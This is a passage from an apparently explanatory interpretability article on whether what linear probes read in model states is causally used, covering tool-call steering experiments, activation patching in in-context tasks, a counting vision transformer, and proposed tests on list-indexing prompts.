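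Removing the depth directions from the residual stream didn't lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing a few distance directions had almost no effect either, although removing the same number of random directions caused substantial drops. But blocking the second layer's head from attending to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random token. As with the filter heads in Llama-70B, the model depended on which tokens it attended to.

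However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the head's query and key vectors instead, they found that the depth and distance signals help determine where the head attends. Removing these signals from the residual stream had not revealed that role. When removing directions has no effect on the model's behavior, the result therefore shows only that the model doesn't need those directions at the place where the researcher removed them.

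They also patched states from correct runs into corrupted ones. Patching the closing bracket's state before the second layer's attention restored almost nothing, while patching it afterwards restored every answer. This clearly identifies the retrieval step in such a small model, but a large model has many more heads that could repeat the search.

### Steering the choice from a list of tools

The fullest evidence that a model uses the choice a probe reads comes from lists of tools. An AI agent's prompt often lists functions the model can call, such as `get_weather` or `play_music`, followed by a user's request. The model has to name the right function, which requires retrieving an item from an in-context list by its content. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their main tests on eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to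 27 billion parameters, including the chat version of the Gemma 3 4B model from the list experiment.

Their prompts end with the beginning of a tool call, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name. For each tool t, the researchers average the residual stream at this last token over two or three example requests, which gives a tool vector m_t. They assign a new request to the tool whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the state h:

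tool = argmax_t (h · m_t) / (|h| |m_t|)

Since |h| is the same for every tool, this is a linear probe with weights m_t/|m_t| and no constant term.

On the function-calling benchmark BFCL, this readout at the last layer found the right tool for 74% of requests in Gemma 3 4B and 53% in Llama 3.1 8B. The models' own calls were right 92% and 90% of the time. But a small text encoder given only the request reached 81%, so the readout may reflect the request's topic, such as the weather, rather than the model's choice of tool.

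The pretrained version of Gemma 3 4B shows that a model may not use information that can be read from it. The same readout found the right tool in 75% of cases, but the model named it in only 3%. Supplying the start of the answer format didn't help.

To test for use, Wu and colleagues added the difference between two tool vectors to the state at the last token:

h ← h + α(m_b − m_a)

In the main experiment, a list of 15 tools gives 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of a requested tool and a new target. The researchers built the vectors from two requests per tool, steered the model on a third request at the last layer with α = 0.7, and counted a success only if the model wrote the target's full name. Gemma 3 4B did so in 56% of pairs, and the largest Gemma and Qwen models did so in up to 78%. Without steering, the models named the target in 0–1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length switched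 at most 3 of the 210 pairs.

These rates partly reflect the tools' names. Four of them begin with `get`, and a change at the last layer affects only the first token the model writes. Steering from `get_weather` to `get_news` therefore promotes a token the model was already going to write. By the researchers' count, at most 165 of the 210 pairs (79%) could switch, so the best models were close to the limit. When every tool had a different first token, Gemma 3 4B switched on 187 pairs instead of 119.

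### Is it only the output token?

Adding a vector that raises the score of the target tool's first token would also switch the call, but that wouldn't show how the model chooses. To check for this, Wu and colleagues built an output direction from the weights that turn the final state into token scores. They compared it with the steering direction at several layers, always adding vectors of the same length. They also tested the steering direction after removing its component along the output direction and restoring its length. The table gives the number of switches out of 210 in Gemma 3 4B, on the list where every tool has a different first token. The model's 34 layers are numbered from 0.

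| Layer | Steering direction | Same, without its output part | Output direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
| 23 | 170 | 101 | 203 | 1 |
| 26 | 184 | 46 | 210 | 1 |
| 33 | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

At the last layer, steering works through the output direction, and it switches only one pair when that direction is removed. At layer 20, the output direction is much less effective than the steering direction, and removing it from the steering direction reduces the number of switches by only seven. Later layers must therefore convert something other than a ready-made token score into the tool's name. The steering direction's advantage over the output direction was largest at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen 3 4B and at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose these layers using the same requests they evaluated,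 but the steering direction was also more effective there when they held out different requests.

In this experiment, steering Gemma at layer 13 had almost no effect. In the list experiment, the requested digit becomes readable at about the same layer. The two experiments use different tasks and different versions of the model, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Zhou's patching results.

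A second control used the model's own states instead of an artificial push. The researchers took two requests for different tools and computed the difference δ between their states at the last token. They then added to the first state either all of δ, only its part along the steering direction (which came from separate example requests), or only the remainder. They measured how strongly the model favoured one tool's first token over the other's. At layer 20 of Gemma, adding all of δ closed 76% of the gap between the two runs on this measure, the part along the steering direction closed 35%, and the remainder closed 20%. A random direction had almost no effect.

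Across five models, the full difference closed at least a fifth of the gap at 29 layers. At those layers, the part of the difference along the steering direction had 30–84% of the full effect. This is good evidence that the models use the direction, but the direction doesn't account for the whole choice.

### Deleting the requested tool

If the state only reflected the subject of the request, changing the list of tools should make little difference. Wu and colleagues took one request for each of the 15 tools, deleted the requested tool from the list, and reran the request. The three models they tested named another listed tool in 35 of 45 cases. The researchers then tried to predict this replacement using the last-token state, once from the run with the full list and once from the run after the deletion. In both cases, they compared the state only with the vectors of the 14 remaining tools.

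| Model | Replacements named | Predicted from the state after deletion | Predicted from the state before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 9 | 1 |

In the last layer, only one of the two predictions was right in 21 cases, and in 18 of those it was the prediction from the state after the deletion (p = 0.001). In the middle layers, that prediction was right in 10 of 12 such cases (p = 0.04). The state therefore depends on the available items as well as the request. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values imply, because they treat the cases as independent although the three models answered the same 15 requests. The test changes the prompt, not the state, so it can't show on its own that the model uses what the probe reads. It complements the steering results by answering the objection that the probe merely reads the topic.

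Steering has limited precision. On a list of real APIs from ToolBench, three from each of five subject areas, it usually moved the call to the right area but reached the exact target in only 23–37% of pairs. A direction built only from area averages produced the same successes and failures in the three models tested. Steering between `send_email` and `send_message` never worked, because their vectors are nearly parallel.

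Digits avoid the problem of shared names, since each is a single token. For `nums[4]`, an experimenter could compute one average of the last-position vectors for prompts whose answer is 3 and another for prompts whose answer is 7, with each index equally common in both groups. Subtracting the 7 average from the 3 average and adding the result at layer 13 should change the answer from 7 to 3 if the later layers use the digit there. As a control, the experimenter could instead add the difference between the output weights for 3 and 7, scaled to the same length.

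The effect of steering may also depend on whether the list contains a 3. If steering works equally well without one, the later layers treat the direction as a value. If it works only when the list contains a 3, the direction may instead help them find that digit in the list.

### Why patching a readable position can fail

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) report a case in which a probe is always right but patching the same position has no effect. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five worked examples of a task, such as converting words to uppercase, followed by a new input, and the model had to infer the task from the examples. The probe assigned each state to whichever of the eight tasks had the nearest average vector. It was 100% accurate at the last token of the examples in all three layers they report, and up to 83% accurate at the first token of the new input.

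The researchers then replaced the state at one of these positions with an average state from another task. If the state controlled the task, the model should have applied the other task to the new input. It never did so at either position in any of the 28 layers. Accuracy stayed at 100% even when they set the state at the last example token to zero in layer 14.

Patching many positions worked for some tasks. The results below are from layer 8, with "write in capitals" as the source task and "repeat the word" as the task to override.

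| States replaced | Task transferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens of the examples | 96% | 87–99% |
| Only the examples' outputs | 94% | 84–98% |
| Only the examples' inputs | 0% | 0–7% |

Distributed encoding would explain the contrast. Suppose n output tokens each carry a copy of the task, u₁ to uₙ, and the new input receives their average:

z = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n

Replacing one copy moves z only 1/n of the way towards the other task. If the model follows whichever task is closer, it switches only after the patch has replaced more than half of the copies. A probe at one token needs only the copy at that token. The measurements roughly fit this account. Replacing one to three output positions transferred the task in 0% of cases, replacing ten did so in 10%, and replacing all of them did so in 90% on average for the pairs tested. The new input also attended more to the examples'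 outputs (a weight of 0.38) than to their inputs (0.12).

Redundancy can't explain all of the failures, however, because replacing all the copies often fails too. Over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, replacing the examples' outputs transferred the task only 16.7% of the time on average, and 40 pairs stayed below 10%. Cheng and Zhang suggest that the states encode templates for the form of the output and not abstract tasks. Consistent with this, transfer between writing a word in capitals and doing the same with a full stop added was 0%. The templates may depend only partly on their exact positions. In a smaller test of the successful pair, transfer was still 55% when the transplanted vectors were shuffled among positions, compared with 95% in the right order.

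The title claims more than the experiment tested, since the researchers patched only two positions, one at a time, and neither was the last token of the prompt. Variengien and Winsor patched the last token and could transfer a question from one story to another. In the list prompts, a late enough patch at the closing line break must work too. Testing the index token or the closing bracket alone can mislead, because if the model has put the digit at both, replacing one copy may change nothing. The researcher should patch the two together before concluding that neither matters.

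### Influence where the probe does badly

Probes can also miss positions that matter. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each as a token. This model produces its answer from an extra token, CLS, that collects information from the patches.

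One experiment used an image with objects A and B and a copy of it without B. The state of A from the two-object image was inserted at the same place in the run on the one-object image. Although A was in both images, doing this in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. The reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. The state of a single object therefore carried some information about the total count. The paper reports that the pattern was general across 20 pairs of images with various counts.

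| Token and depth | Probe for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Weak | Can change the answer |
| Object, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | About 90% | None |
| CLS, final layers | About 90% or higher | Changes the answer |

The researchers tentatively suggest that attention carries rough information from the objects to CLS in the middle layers. A probe can already read a count from CLS in those layers, but attention keeps writing to CLS, so a patched count doesn't last. In the final layers, the model no longer transfers information from the objects. Part of this follows from the architecture. After the last attention step, an object's token has no route to CLS, so it can't affect the answer however well a probe can read it.

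The probes' low accuracy in the middle layers is less conclusive. The probe had only 750 training examples for vectors of 768 numbers, so more images might have raised its accuracy. It also had to predict the exact count, but a vaguer signal might be enough to move an answer from 1 to 2. When the researchers patched states from images with three or four objects, the answer often moved in the right direction without reaching the correct number.

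List prompts have the same structure. The vectors at the six digits can affect the answer only through later attention steps, so at the final layer a probe can read them but they can no longer affect the answer. Later attention may still replace a digit that a probe can read at the last position, as it can replace the count in CLS in the middle layers.

### Are the leftover digits in use?

To test whether Gemma uses the first item in the late layers when it is a distractor, an experimenter can run two prompts that differ only in that digit, `[2,8,1,9,7,4]` and `[5,8,1,9,7,4]`, both followed by `nums[4]`. The experimenter then copies the last-position state at a late layer from the second run into the first run. Any difference between the two states comes from the first digit.

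The correct answer is 7 in both prompts, so the output will usually stay the same. The experimenter should therefore compare the scores of all ten digits. If the scores barely change while the probe's reading changes from 2 to 5, the digit is readable but has little influence on the answer from that layer on. The same patch with `nums[0]` is a positive control, since at a late enough layer it should change the output from 2 to 5.

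After the final layer, we can calculate the effect directly. Let δ be the difference between the two states. Apart from the overall rescaling by normalisation, it changes the score of digit d by an amount proportional to

w_d · (g ∘ δ)

where w_d and g are the output weights and normalisation weights introduced earlier. Only the differences between the ten scores affect which digit wins, and these depend on at most nine directions out of 2,560. A distractor can therefore be perfectly readable in any of the other directions without affecting the choice of digit. In earlier layers, the information might also serve a later prediction, because the tokens that follow can attend to the line break.

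The falling accuracy for the items at index 1 and index 5 raises a different question, whether later layers overwrite them. To test this for index 1, the experimenter can vary only the second digit and follow the difference between the two states from layer to layer:

δ_ℓ = δ_{ℓ−1} + ΔAttn_ℓ + ΔMLP_ℓ

The last two terms are the differences between the two runs in what the layer's attention and MLP write. If a layer cancels the distractor, these terms point against δ_{ℓ−1} and δ becomes shorter. If δ keeps its length while the rest of the vector grows, the digit is still there but makes up a smaller part of the vector. Later layers normalise their input, so this dilution can also reduce the digit's influence.

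Even real cancellation might not help the model answer. To test this, the experimenter can replace the cancelling component's output at the last position with its average over prompts that differ only in the second digit. If the cancellation suppresses a competitor, the 8 should stay readable and its score should rise relative to the 7's. If the 8 stays readable but the scores don't change, the answer didn't depend on erasing the 8.

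Late layers can reduce the winning answer's lead. Wu and colleagues found that the last layer's MLP narrowed the gap between the tool the model was about to name and its competitor in 27 of 32 runs of the chat version of Gemma 3 4B and in 30 of 32 runs of Qwen 3 4B.
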